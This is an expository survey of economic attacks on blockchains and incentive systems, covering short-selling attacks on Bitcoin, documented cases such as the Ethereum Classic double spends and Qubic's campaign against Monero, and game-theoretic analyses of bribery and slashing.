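Wang and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times. The market makers typically detected the attack in about 80 minutes, the attacker withdrew a median of $0.89 billion, and the attacker never made a profit. They also found from real trading records that the attacker would have to add $15.3 billion of contracts in a week, three times the largest weekly increase between 2020 and 2025. Even that would not recover the $24.1 billion cost, because a short position of that size cannot earn more than $15.3 billion, even if bitcoin becomes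 worthless. With the 40 per cent fall and 5 per cent betting cost from the validator example, the attacker would need a short position of about $69 billion to recover the cost.

Wang and colleagues estimate the most that an attacker could withdraw through each type of market:

| Where the attacker bets | Upper limit on cash withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Derivatives on cryptocurrency exchanges | $1.02 billion |
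| Futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | $2.1 billion |
| Funds that hold bitcoin | $3.5 billion |
| Decentralised exchanges | $0.08 billion |
| Private deals through brokers | $0.5 billion |

They do not add these amounts, because they expect trouble in one market to make traders withdraw from the others. Their most optimistic combined figure is $1.4 billion. Even if an attacker could collect every maximum, the total would be $7.2 billion, less than a third of the estimated cost.

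The 80-minute figure is less reliable than the general finding that large bets attract attention. Wang and colleagues calibrated and checked the simulation against the same event, the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They acknowledge that this is circular and that FTX's misuse of customer funds has no equivalent in an attack on the ledger. The simulated market makers also start with a 5 per cent estimate of the probability of an attack. Firms that thought an attack much less likely would need more evidence to reach the same conclusion.

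The model's treatment of a patient attacker has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who spreads the trades over 30 days has more than a 95 per cent chance of being noticed. That requires a detection chance of about 9.5 per cent each day. At 1 per cent a day, the total would be only 26 per cent.

The cost estimate is also open to question. It covers machines that provide 382 exahashes a second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), just over half of the 750 that Wang and colleagues attribute to the whole network. Someone who added that much new capacity would have only about 34 per cent of the enlarged total, and would need to add more than 750 exahashes a second to obtain a majority. The 382 figure applies to an attacker who takes over existing machines, and some attackers may already own them.

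These problems do not make the attack profitable for an ordinary outsider. Even if the machines cost only $6.77 billion, as Farokhnia and Goharshady estimated, $1.02 billion would cover just 15 per cent of that. Wang and colleagues also tested a market with more trading and weaker defences, and the ratio rose only to 0.15.

### Attackers whom the estimate does not fit

A miner who already owns the machines has much lower costs. Rosenthal estimates that a miner with 30 per cent of the computing power would give up about $425 million in rewards while mining in secret. If the attack lowered bitcoin's price by 20 per cent for a year, the miner would lose nearly $1.5 billion more in future income. The total is almost $2 billion, not counting the cost of maintaining the short position.

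Wang and colleagues' $1.02 billion would cover about half of this cost, compared with 4 per cent of the cost they estimated themselves. The comparison is rough because the two analyses describe different attacks. A miner who already planned to leave the business would not care about the lost future income, and the remaining cost of $425 million is less than half of $1.02 billion. Rosenthal suggests that a miner with old machines might consider such an attack shortly before mining rewards halve in 2028. But others would notice that a miner who had been finding nearly a third of all blocks had stopped, and the exchanges could identify the miner and obstruct payment.

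Several owners could also combine their machines. Wang and colleagues report that the ten largest publicly traded mining companies together had about 370 exahashes a second, close to the 382 needed, but they argue that buying or coordinating these companies would be slow and attract attention from shareholders and regulators. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) models an attacker who recruits existing miners instead of buying equipment, which makes the price of machines a poor measure of the attack's cost.

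Other attacks do not require a majority. In *Your Loss is My Gain*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026) studied Ethereum's staking pools, which combine many people's coins and issue tradable tokens representing shares in the pool. A rival validator could reduce a pool's earnings and bet that the pool's token would lose value, without creating conflicting ledgers or stopping the network. In simulations for three pools, the bet had a 58 to 92 per cent chance of making money. With 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) as collateral, profits averaged 0.80 to 5.46 ether, whereas staking the same amount honestly for 60 days would earn about 0.49.

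The simulated attacker controlled a quarter of all staked ether, so a profit of a few coins would matter little unless the attacker could make much larger bets. Yang and colleagues also assume that token prices will react to poor earnings as they have in the past. They found that pools with higher earnings tended to have higher token returns later, but this correlation does not prove that deliberately lowering a pool's earnings would lower its token's price. For Lido, the largest pool, the attack did far less damage than was needed to make the bet worthwhile.

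Some attackers do not want a profit. In a 2023 discussion on a cryptography mailing list, Ray Dillinger argued that rewriting more than six blocks would make bitcoin worthless within a minute, before the attackers could sell anything they had stolen. Hallam-Baker (2023), in *Incentive Politics*, replied that some people would want bitcoin to become worthless. Hallam-Baker would gladly pay a million dollars to destroy it and end its carbon emissions, and expected that richer people felt the same way. In Hallam-Baker's view, arguments from self-interest fail because the people who make them show "insufficient imagination" about what others want.

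Wang and colleagues exclude attackers who are willing to lose money, including governments. They point out that even a government would struggle to hide 1.4 million new machines drawing more than five gigawatts. But secrecy matters less to an attacker who does not need to build a short position or persuade an exchange to pay. A government may also be able to take control of machines already operating in its territory.

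### How much the argument proves

Ford and Böhme's premises show that a designer cannot rule out a profitable attack by studying the payoffs inside the network. This is weaker than their claim that the argument "effectively guarantees the existence of attacks" on every open system that assumes its participants are rational. Such an attack may not be available at any given moment, because the attacker also needs a large enough market, enough secrecy and an exchange that will pay. Wang and colleagues give good reasons to think that at least one of these conditions was missing for an outsider who wanted to profit from attacking Bitcoin in January 2026.

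Ford and Böhme also go too far in saying that assuming rationality offers "no actual benefit". If the largest available bet is worth less than the cost of an attack, penalties do deter people who only want money. But this protection depends on markets that the network's designer doesn't control. Wang and colleagues estimate that their ratio was 0.08 at the market peak in late 2021 and 0.02 a year later, after FTX failed, a fourfold change in the attacker's prospects, although both figures are far below 1. Ford and Böhme predicted that such protection would weaken as a network grew, because a more valuable currency attracts larger and more developed markets for betting against it.

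Ford and Böhme allow several exceptions. In a closed network whose members have signed contracts under their real names, the threat of lawsuits may keep rational members honest. A national cryptocurrency could similarly require verified identities, so that the police could find and arrest an attacker. They also exempt an open network that uses rewards only to attract people, if most of them then behave honestly even when cheating would pay. Such a network relies on its participants' honesty for protection.

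## Recorded cases of outside stakes changing behaviour

Ford and Böhme describe an attacker who joins an open network, bets against its currency and then breaks the network. None of the best-documented attacks on open networks is known to have followed this plan. Those attackers had other motives, such as making money on exchanges or promoting a rival token. But in ordinary finance, people have bet against a company and then harmed it or exposed its faults.

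### Ethereum Classic and its rented miners

Ethereum Classic is a small proof-of-work currency that split from Ethereum in 2016. Like Bitcoin, it relies on miners not wanting to damage a currency that gives them a steady income. This works best when mining machines have no other use. But in 2019 Ethereum Classic shared its mining algorithm with Ethereum, which had about 22 times as much computing power, according to BreakerMag's *The Ethereum Classic 51% Attack Is the Height of Crypto-Irony*. An attacker could rent Ethereum machines for a few hours, and neither the attacker nor the machines' owners would lose much if Ethereum Classic collapsed.

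On 5 January 2019 the exchange Coinbase noticed that someone had rewritten part of Ethereum Classic's ledger. ESJ's *Coinbase, Bitfly Say Reorganizations Detected on Ethereum Classic's Blockchain* (2019) quotes the company's first count, which found double spends of 88,500 ETC (the network's currency), worth about $460,000. Coinbase raised its total later the same day, according to ITPro's *Coinbase halts trading of Ethereum Classic after attack*. The law firm Perkins Coie gives 219,500 ETC, or $1.1 million, in *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability*. Ethereum Classic's developers at first denied that there had been an attack. BreakerMag thought the attacker had probably rented machines but could not confirm it.

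The attack of 31 July 2020 left better evidence because a software bug stopped some computers from switching to the attacker's chain, so they kept a copy of the history the attacker had erased. Bitquery, a company that analyses ledgers, compared the two versions in *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*.

Over three days the attacker withdrew about 807,000 ETC from an exchange, apparently OKEx, and then began mining a secret chain with machines rented through the online market NiceHash. The attacker moved the coins to other wallets they controlled on the secret chain, while sending the same coins back to the exchange in small amounts on the public chain. The exchange credited these deposits, which gave the attacker hours to sell the balance for dollars or bitcoin. After about 12 hours the attacker published the secret chain, which removed the deposits from the ledger and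 left the attacker with the coins again.

The attacker double-spent coins worth $5.6 million, about 29 times the roughly $192,000 it cost to rent the machines, even at twice the usual rental price. As Budish's analysis predicts, the attacker also earned block rewards on the secret chain. These came to about 13,000 ETC, which would repay nearly half the rent if valued at the same price as the double-spent coins.

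The same miner attacked again on 6 August and tried to double-spend 465,444 ETC, worth about $3.3 million. In *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August*, Bitquery traced about 238,000 ETC, or $1.68 million, that went through. A third attack on 29 August replaced more than 7,000 blocks, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

These accounts mention no bet against ETC. The attacker profited from exchanges that accepted deposits and later lost them. After the July attack, the attacker also had about 807,000 ETC left to sell and so needed the price not to fall, whereas a short seller would have wanted it to. Budish's equations already cover such a theft, since the prize was much larger than the cost of the machines. But Bitquery did not identify the attacker, who could also have held a short position elsewhere.

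### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Monero, a proof-of-work currency designed for privacy, pays miners in new coins, and its design relies on miners wanting to earn as many as possible. In August 2025 Qubic, a separate network with its own token, began a mining campaign against it. According to Lee and Kim (2025) in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Qubic reported selling the Monero it mined and spending the proceeds on bonuses for its miners and on buying and destroying its own tokens. Qubic could therefore benefit from a higher token price, or from publicity, even if its miners earned less Monero than they would have by mining honestly.

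Qubic never held a sustained majority of Monero's mining during the campaign it called a "51% takeover". Monero conceals who receives each block reward, so Lee and Kim combined records from several computers with network traffic that Monero users had collected. They checked the results against keys Qubic published after each week of mining. They attributed 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks they observed to Qubic, or 23.4 per cent. Qubic's share approached or passed 50 per cent in a few individual hours but never reached 51 per cent over a full day or week.

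The hours in which Qubic found more than half of Monero's blocks do not prove that it briefly controlled most of the computing power. Monero adds about 30 blocks an hour, and a miner with 35 per cent of the power, roughly Qubic's share in several of its most active periods, would find more than half of them by luck in about 3 per cent of hours.

The campaign still disrupted the network. Qubic practised selfish mining, keeping newly found blocks secret for a while. Normally, when two Monero miners find competing blocks, the network discards only one. During the campaign, it more often discarded several in a row, including many of Qubic's own.

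Lee and Kim compared Qubic's rewards with what it would have earned by mining honestly. Across ten periods of selfish mining and the gaps that followed them, Qubic obtained 11,045 blocks, 4 per cent fewer than the about 11,505 it would have obtained honestly. The shortfall would have been about 8 per cent without Monero's automatic difficulty adjustment, which made puzzles easier during the gaps and, Lee and Kim estimate, gave Qubic an extra 462 blocks.

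The financial sacrifice was small. Monero pays 0.6 coins a block, and its price ranged from about $236 to $343 during the campaign, so 460 missing blocks were worth between $65,000 and $95,000. The campaign would be a mistake in a model that counts only Monero rewards, but a modest gain from publicity or token sales could have made up for the loss.

Nobody has shown that Qubic made such a gain. Its token fell 43 per cent between 1 August and 17 October, although an insider could have sold when it was trading about 26 per cent above its starting price. Monero's price ended the period 1 per cent lower, and Lee and Kim report no short position against it. They mention a possible Goldfinger attack, meant to profit from damage to Monero, but the lack of a lasting price fall gives that explanation little support.

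Monero's users also made the campaign harder. Volunteers intercepted messages on Qubic's network, reconstructed some of its secret blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and withholding transactions needed to complete a block. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the volunteers reduced Qubic's earnings.

### The vote on a Ukraine minerals deal

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a proposed result is disputed, people who have locked up a token called UMA vote on whether the event happened, and those who vote for the losing answer lose some of their locked tokens. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), about 1.5 per cent of proposed results are disputed, and UMA's designers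 intended that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from a false result.

These rules give voters a reason to agree with one another, usually on the truth because it is the obvious answer. A survey of prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, warns that voters may abandon the truth if large token holders back something else. At the time of the survey, five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65 per cent, enough to decide a result.

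In March 2025 these voters settled a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that traders had exchanged about $7 million of the contracts. Someone proposed "yes" as the result, and someone else challenged it. The voters upheld "yes", although the two countries had not reached an agreement.

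Suspicion fell on BornTooLate.eth, a wallet that held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, voted "yes" and was one of the five largest voters. cryptonewz's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) estimates that those tokens would have cost more than $2 million, while the largest winner on the contract made just over $55,000. The wallet had started buying tokens over a year earlier. The article does not show that its owner held any "yes" contracts.

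The difference between $2 million and $55,000 does not rule out manipulation, because a voter keeps the tokens after the vote. If the voter and the largest winner were the same person, they would have profited unless the tokens lost more than about 2.75 per cent of their value. One person could also have spread winning bets across several accounts.

*Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* includes a different explanation from a Polymarket user known as Tenadome, who said the large voters were mostly connected with the UMA team and did not trade on Polymarket. According to Tenadome, they ignored Polymarket's clarification of the rules to collect their rewards and avoid slashing. If Tenadome is right, no outside stake was involved, and UMA's own incentives produced the false result. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its clarification but refused refunds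 because it did not consider this a "market failure".

Liu and colleagues object that UMA has no independent check on its voters, because whichever answer wins counts as correct. They propose letting anyone appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could slash the stakes of people who voted falsely. They would also require that controlling a vote take a stake at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. A prediction market can estimate this gain from its record of the bets that each vote will settle.

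### Bets against companies

Borussia Dortmund is a German football club whose shares trade on the stock exchange. Anyone can bet that those shares will fall, and the market relies on criminal law to prevent people from causing a fall by violence. On 11 April 2017 Sergej W. set off three bombs beside the team's bus as it left a hotel for a Champions League match. The explosions injured the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer. W. had used borrowed money to buy put options on the club's shares, and he left letters that falsely blamed Islamists.

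Suspicious options trades helped investigators find W. Early press reports put his possible profit at up to €3.9 million, but prosecutors at the trial put it at about half a million. The shares did not collapse. In November 2018 a Dortmund court found him guilty of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He had admitted the bombing but denied that he meant to kill anyone. The case shows that a short position can lead someone to commit a violent crime. It also supports the argument that such bets attract attention.

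Security researchers who find a flaw in a medical device normally tell the manufacturer and allow time for a repair. This custom relies on researchers wanting recognition, a fee or safer patients. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators and took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling. Muddy Waters openly bet against St. Jude by shorting its shares and agreed to pay MedSec partly out of the profits. It published its report on 25 August, leaving out the details needed to carry out an attack, and the shares fell about 5 per cent that day.

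St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the home transmitters connected to the implants had security flaws, though it knew of no harm to patients. That August the agency announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers. Muddy Waters had not created the flaws or attacked a device, but its short position changed whom MedSec told and when. This may have exposed patients to greater risk while St. Jude worked on repairs. MedSec argued that St. Jude would otherwise have ignored the problem. If so, the bet made patients safer in the end.

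A lender usually wants the borrower to stay solvent, and bond contracts rely on this when they let bondholders decide whether to enforce a minor breach. A credit default swap can reverse that interest. It works like insurance on a loan and pays the buyer if the borrower defaults. A lender who owns more of this insurance than bonds may gain more from a default than from repayment.

The American telephone company Windstream accused the hedge fund Aurelius, one of its bondholders, of acting against it to profit from credit default swaps. In 2015 Windstream transferred much of its network to a new company and rented it back. Two years later Aurelius declared that this broke the terms of Windstream's bonds, although Windstream was still paying its bondholders. In February 2019 a federal judge in New York agreed with Aurelius and awarded it more than $310 million. Windstream filed for bankruptcy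 ten days later, and its chief executive said Aurelius had sought its profit at the expense of everyone else involved with the company.

Aurelius did not publish its swap holdings, so outsiders cannot calculate what it gained from the bankruptcy. The judge found that Windstream had broken the contract. A bondholder without swaps might also have sued, but it would have had to consider that winning could bankrupt the company that owed it money.

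### A thermometer and a news report

Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes that one person can easily influence or falsify. Until April 2026, Polymarket used readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings, and the station's operators had little reason to expect anyone to profit from a false one.

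On the evening of 6 April, a French weather station recorded a sudden rise of 4°C. On the evening of 15 April, its reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). People had bet roughly $1.4 million on Polymarket on the two days' temperatures, with more than twice the usual amount bet on each day. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes one trader who bet $119 on an unusually high temperature on 15 April and made $21,398. The bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader later deleted the account.

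Météo-France, the French weather service, inspected the station and told DL News that it had filed a complaint about tampering. The analytics company Bubblemaps found no similar rise at other stations nearby. Polymarket users suggested that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter. Police were still investigating when NPR reported the case on 23 April, and nobody had publicly linked the trader to the station. If someone did tamper with it, a household item may have been enough to affect $1.4 million in bets, without any influence over Polymarket. Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, but future bettors still have the same incentive to tamper.

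In March 2026 bettors tried to change a news report. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that a missile had landed near Beit Shemesh on 10 March. People who had bet that Iran would not strike Israel that day stood to lose. Some of them threatened to kill Fabian unless he rewrote the story, as he describes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026). At least one also offered him a share of the profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* puts the bets on the strike at $23 million.

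Fabian considered changing the report but stood by it and went to the police. NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike* reports that Polymarket banned the accounts of those involved and promised to give their details to the authorities. The bettors failed because Fabian refused to change the report, at some risk to himself. Polymarket had no financial penalty that could have protected him, since the people threatening him already expected to lose their bets.

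Other suspicious bets in 2026 involved no attempt to change an outcome. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case concerning inside knowledge, in which US prosecutors charged a soldier who allegedly bet $33,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and came away with more than $400,000. Some markets also take bets on wildfires, which a bettor could start. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports experts' warnings that this could lead to disaster, but the warnings do not rest on a known case of someone starting a fire to win a bet.

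### How many attackers had a short position

Three of these eight cases involve a short position on the asset that was harmed, though in the Windstream case the short position is only alleged. This count treats all the attacks on Ethereum Classic as one case.

| Case | Known or suspected outside stake | Short position on the attacked asset |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | Money from exchanges, with rented machines | None known |
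| Monero | Qubic's token and publicity | None known |
| UMA vote | Possible bet on the minerals deal | None known |
| Borussia Dortmund | Put options on the club's shares | Yes |
| St. Jude Medical | Short sale of the company's shares | Yes |
| Windstream | Credit default swaps on its debt | Alleged |
| Paris weather station | Bet on the temperature | No |
| Emanuel Fabian | Bet on a missile strike | No |

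All three short positions come from ordinary finance. In the two cases from 2026, people bet on an event rather than on a price, and the same may be true of the UMA vote. Someone who bets on an event profits directly from a false temperature reading or a false vote. This is easier than the task facing Ford and Böhme's newcomer, who must break a network and then hope that its currency falls.

The list is incomplete because people can hide their bets. A ledger shows that someone rewrote it but not what that person held in a brokerage account. The known cases came to light because Muddy Waters announced its position, W.'s trades looked suspicious, and weather enthusiasts happened to be watching a thermometer. A more careful attacker could make the attack look like a software fault or an ordinary theft. The list also omits the many traders who bet against a currency or company every day and never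 try to harm it, so it cannot show how often an outside stake leads to an attack.

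## Bribes, coalitions and penalties the attackers can block

Most of the traders and gamblers in these cases already had something to gain from a falling price or a false result. An attacker can also create an outside incentive by paying participants to break the rules. Incentive guarantees usually depend on participants acting separately, without side payments, and on someone carrying out the penalties. An attacker can undermine both conditions, sometimes at surprisingly little cost.

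### A bribe that the briber never pays

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribery scheme that Andrew Miller devised. The scheme targets systems that reward people for voting with the majority, much like the UMA votes that settle disputes on Polymarket.

Suppose people vote on whether a false statement is true. Each voter earns *P* for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. Everyone voting "false" is an equilibrium, because anyone who expects the others to vote "false" does best by doing the same. But everyone voting "true" is also an equilibrium, for the same reason.

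The briber now promises that if "false" wins, anyone who voted "true" will receive *P* + ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small extra amount. If "true" wins, the briber pays nothing.

| Vote | Most others vote "false" | Most others vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | *P* | 0 |
| "True", without the promise | 0 | *P* |
| "True", with the promise | *P* + ε | *P* |

If *P* is 10 and ε is 1, a "true" vote earns 11 instead of 10 when the others vote "false", and 10 instead of nothing when they vote "true". Voters who care only about these payoffs therefore all vote "true", and the briber owes them nothing. They don't need to believe the attack will succeed, since the briber has promised to pay them if it fails.

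Buterin applied the same reasoning to Bitcoin, which then paid miners 25 bitcoin a block. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoin to anyone who mined a block on the attacker's version of the chain, payable if that version lost. For six blocks, the promises would total about 150 bitcoin, however much the miners' machines had cost. Buterin assumed that the attacker would either cheat many merchants at once, leaving no single victim with a strong reason to outbid the attacker, or bet on a fall in bitcoin's price.

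These are examples of a general theorem. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who cannot change a game's rules or punish anyone, but can promise the players money. Let *z* be the combination of moves the outsider wants, and let *z*ᵢ be player *i*'s part in it. The least the outsider must actually pay to bring it about is

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ maxₓ [*u*ᵢ(*x*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)],

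which adds up the most that each player could gain by being the only one to depart from *z*. In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain this way, so the total is zero. An outsider can therefore bring about an outcome for free if and only if it is already a Nash equilibrium. *Game Implementation* (2022) extends this to sets of outcomes, which are free when no player would want to leave the set while the others stay inside it.

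So a designer who has proved that honesty is an equilibrium still has to check for harmful equilibria. Defenders can use the theorem too, since honest voting is also an equilibrium and a wealthy supporter could secure it by promising payments of their own. But this costs nothing only if the supporter acts first. Once the briber has offered 11 to losing voters, each of 99 honest voters could gain 1 by switching, so the supporter would have to pay 99 to restore honesty. The briber could then raise the offer.

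### Whether voters would believe the promise

The theorem assumes that the outsider can see what the players do and that they trust the outsider to pay. Buterin suggests that a briber could gain their trust through a good reputation, a trusted third party, or a smart contract, which is a program on a ledger that holds money and pays it out automatically.

The briber must set aside enough money to cover the bribes, even if they expect to keep it. With 99 voters, the most they could owe is 49 × 11 = 539, if 49 voters choose "true" and lose.

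Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a way to raise the amount a briber must be able to promise. Voters put down deposits, and the closer the vote, the more the minority forfeits, up to the whole deposit when the vote is almost even. If each voter deposits 1,000, the briber must promise each one 1,011 to cover the lost deposit, the lost reward and the extra 1. The most the briber could owe rises to 49,539. A successful briber would still pay nothing, but far fewer people could credibly promise that much.

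Buterin also considered letting each vote decide who deserved a reward in the previous one, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later vote as well. This defense is fragile because voters who expect someone to buy one vote in the distant future have a reason to cooperate with the briber in every vote before it.

### Whether voters could outwit the briber

The voters could try to take the briber's money and still produce the right answer, "false". If 50 vote "false" and 49 vote "true", "false" wins. The 50 earn 10 each from the system and the 49 collect 11 each from the briber, for a total of 1,039, compared with 990 if everyone had voted honestly.

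Buterin doubts that such an agreement would last, because the 50 would rather be among the 49. Suppose the voters agree to choose at random, voting "true" slightly less than half of the time. If "true" pays a voter more on average, that voter earns more by always choosing it. When enough voters reason this way, "true" wins and the briber pays nothing.

Readers found a gap in this argument. DanielVarga (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, described a 99-player version in which every player also loses 1 if the attack succeeds. A commenter, Woett, pointed out that a split of 50 honest players to 49 is then a stable equilibrium. Each of the honest 50 earns 10, but would end up with only 9 by switching, because the attack would then succeed. The briber would have to pay the other 49.

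Buterin replied in the same discussion that such an exact balance could not survive in a large group, where people misunderstand, make mistakes and act at different times. He preferred to assume that no single participant decides the result, since nobody can prove that the chance of this is above any given figure. DanielVarga thought the voters could still escape if each realised that the others were reasoning in the same way. Buterin agreed that such voters should vote "true" with a probability just under half. But this works only if they know a good deal about one another's reasoning, and strangers in an open network know very little about it.

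Bitcoin has nevertheless survived. Buterin's 2015 essay suggests that enough miners may be altruistic to make attackers unsure they would succeed, but it adds that a designer who can rely on altruism has less need for elaborate incentives.

### Why small participants are cheap to bribe

A participant who would suffer from an attack may still accept a small bribe to support it, because refusing would probably not prevent it. Suppose a participant would lose *L* if the attack succeeded, and has a probability π of casting the deciding vote. Accepting the bribe then adds π*L* to the participant's expected loss, so any larger bribe is worth taking.

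With 99 voters, a single voter decides the result only if the other 98 split evenly. If each of the 98 has a 60 per cent chance of voting honestly, independently of the others, an even split happens about 1.1 per cent of the time. Someone who would lose $1,000 from the attack should therefore accept a bribe of a little over $11. The briber could pay all 99 for about $1,100, although together they would lose $99,000. With 999 voters, the chance of an even split is less than one in 10 billion, and almost any bribe would be enough.

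Bribing more people than necessary can cost less. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives the example of a three-member committee voting on a proposal its members dislike. Suppose each member's loss if it passes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that member knows the amount. A bribe of just over 8/27 to each of the three, or about 0.89 in total, guarantees that all of them vote for the proposal. If the briber approached only two and the third always voted against, each of the two would be decisive whenever the other accepted, so the briber would have to pay them 1 each, or 2 in total, to be certain of their votes. The paper connects this with testimony that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury.

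*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that a briber who can pay decisive voters differently may end up paying little or nothing. For example, the briber might promise each voter a large sum if their vote decides the result and a trivial sum otherwise. Everyone accepts and the proposal passes easily, so no single vote is decisive and the briber never owes the large sums.

Secret ballots protect ordinary elections from bribery because a briber can't check how people voted. Most validators lack this protection because they sign their votes and send them to the whole network.

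### Bribery from outside the network

Buterin's briber has to pay a great deal if the attack fails. Zhang and colleagues designed a scheme in which neither the briber nor the participants lose anything. The briber, whom they call the magnate, sets up a contract on a separate ledger, and participants in the target network enrol by leaving a deposit there. They must keep following the network's rules until those enrolled hold enough power to rewrite the network's ledger, which is always at least half in the model. They must then carry out a double spend, and they share the proceeds. Anyone who disobeys forfeits the deposit. If too few people enrol, they all get their deposits back.

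Suppose a participant earns 5 for honest work and a total of 8 for joining a successful attack, but ends up with −95 after attacking alone. A participant who stays out of a successful attack earns nothing.

| Choice | Too few enrol | Enough enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out and follow the rules | 5 | 0 |
| Enrol and obey the contract | 5 | 8 |

Without the contract, a lone attacker gets −95 instead of 5, so honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone is worse off. With the contract, a participant who enrols never earns less than one who stays out and may earn more. Zhang and colleagues prove that everyone enrolling is now a strict equilibrium and honesty no longer is. In this example, their formula requires a deposit of more than 103 (8 plus 95) to ensure that nobody gains by disobeying.

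The magnate makes money from the double spend and so doesn't need to bet on a fall in the price. Ford and Böhme's argument requires a betting market large enough to pay for the attack, but this attack doesn't. The magnate also doesn't need to own machines or stake in the target network. However, someone must hand over goods valuable enough to give more than half of the network a worthwhile share. The magnate also needs a second ledger that is safe from the same attack, and a perfectly reliable way to send the contract information about what is happening on the first.

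The two payoffs in the "too few enrol" column are equal, so a small cost can change the result. If tying up the deposit costs 0.1 in lost interest, enrolling earns only 4.9 when the attempt fails, and participants who expect failure will stay out. The magnate could compensate them but would then have to pay for every failed attempt.

Zhang and colleagues knew of no major cryptocurrency that had suffered an attack of this kind. They suggest that such an attack may be too hard to publicise and coordinate, that participants may fear a collapse in the currency's price, or that some participants are honest even at their own expense. The possible price collapse is a serious problem for the theorem, which assumes that a successful attack leaves every participant better off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a secure network needs either enough people who are honest regardless of profit or a police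 force that can punish those who aren't.

### Slashing as a price on bribes

Slashing is meant to make each participant expensive to bribe. In *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* (a16z crypto, 2023), Kannan and Deb argue for it by comparing the least an attacker would have to spend with the most an attack could yield.

Kannan and Deb first consider networks without slashing, whose designers often rely on the fear that an attack would ruin the currency. This fear should be strongest when a successful attack would make the coins worthless. But a validator who refuses the bribe would still lose everything if the attack succeeded, so even a tiny bribe is better than nothing. If the attack fails, the coins keep their value, and the briber needs to offer only slightly more than the reward for honest work. A briber who promises both payments can therefore corrupt a third of the validators for almost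 nothing. They explain that this works because all holders share the damage, while only those who accept the bribe receive it.

In some systems, an attack might not lower the price of the staked asset. EigenLayer lets people who have staked ether use the same stake to secure other services. An attack on one of those services could succeed without making ether less valuable.

With slashing, a validator who accepts the bribe loses their stake, while one who refuses keeps it even if the attack succeeds, so each bribe must exceed the validator's stake. If 300 validators have staked 100 coins each and the attacker needs a third of them, the bribes must total more than 10,000 coins, and doubling everyone's stake would double that minimum.

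*The case against slashing?*, a 2024 blog post, objects that this calculation leaves out the fall in the coin's price. If the price drops by 40 per cent, a validator who refuses the bribe keeps 100 coins worth only what 60 were before. A bribe worth slightly more than 60 coins at the original price would then be enough, which reduces the total from 10,000 to 6,000.

*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) proves a general version of this result for bribes that validators receive whether or not the attack succeeds. With slashing, honesty is an equilibrium as long as no validator's bribe exceeds the value of their deposit before the attack. But everyone accepting bribes is also an equilibrium if each bribe is worth more than the deposit would be after the attack. In the example, bribes worth between 60 and 100 coins can lead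 to either outcome, depending on what validators expect of one another. If an attack would make the coins worthless, almost any bribe can sustain the equilibrium in which everyone accepts. A price collapse, which Nakamoto hoped would deter attackers, therefore makes slashing less effective against bribery.

Karakostas and colleagues also estimated how much money a briber would need to be sure of overcoming slashing. For Ethereum, the estimate was $21.5 billion, a third of the $64.6 billion its validators had deposited on 26 January 2024. For Polkadot, a smaller network, it was $30 million. If the briber has less than the required amount, there is always an equilibrium in which too few validators accept the bribe for the attack to succeed, but there may also be one in which enough accept.

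### A coalition that controls its own punishment

These estimates assume that the network will confiscate the attackers' stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang drop this assumption. They also challenge the usual explanation of why slashing prevents coalitions, which is that validators cannot safely look for accomplices. According to this explanation, a validator has to sign two conflicting blocks and see who follows to find out who would join. If nobody does, the two signatures are enough for the network to take the validator's stake.

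In Chung and Liu-Zhang's construction, validators instead register their interest through a public contract. A registration states an intention and is not evidence of double-signing. If those who register by the deadline hold too little voting power, they all keep following the rules and lose nothing. If they hold enough, they sign conflicting blocks, keep slashing transactions out of the ledger, and withdraw their stakes. They can prevent slashing because a slashing transaction has no effect until validators approve a block that contains it.

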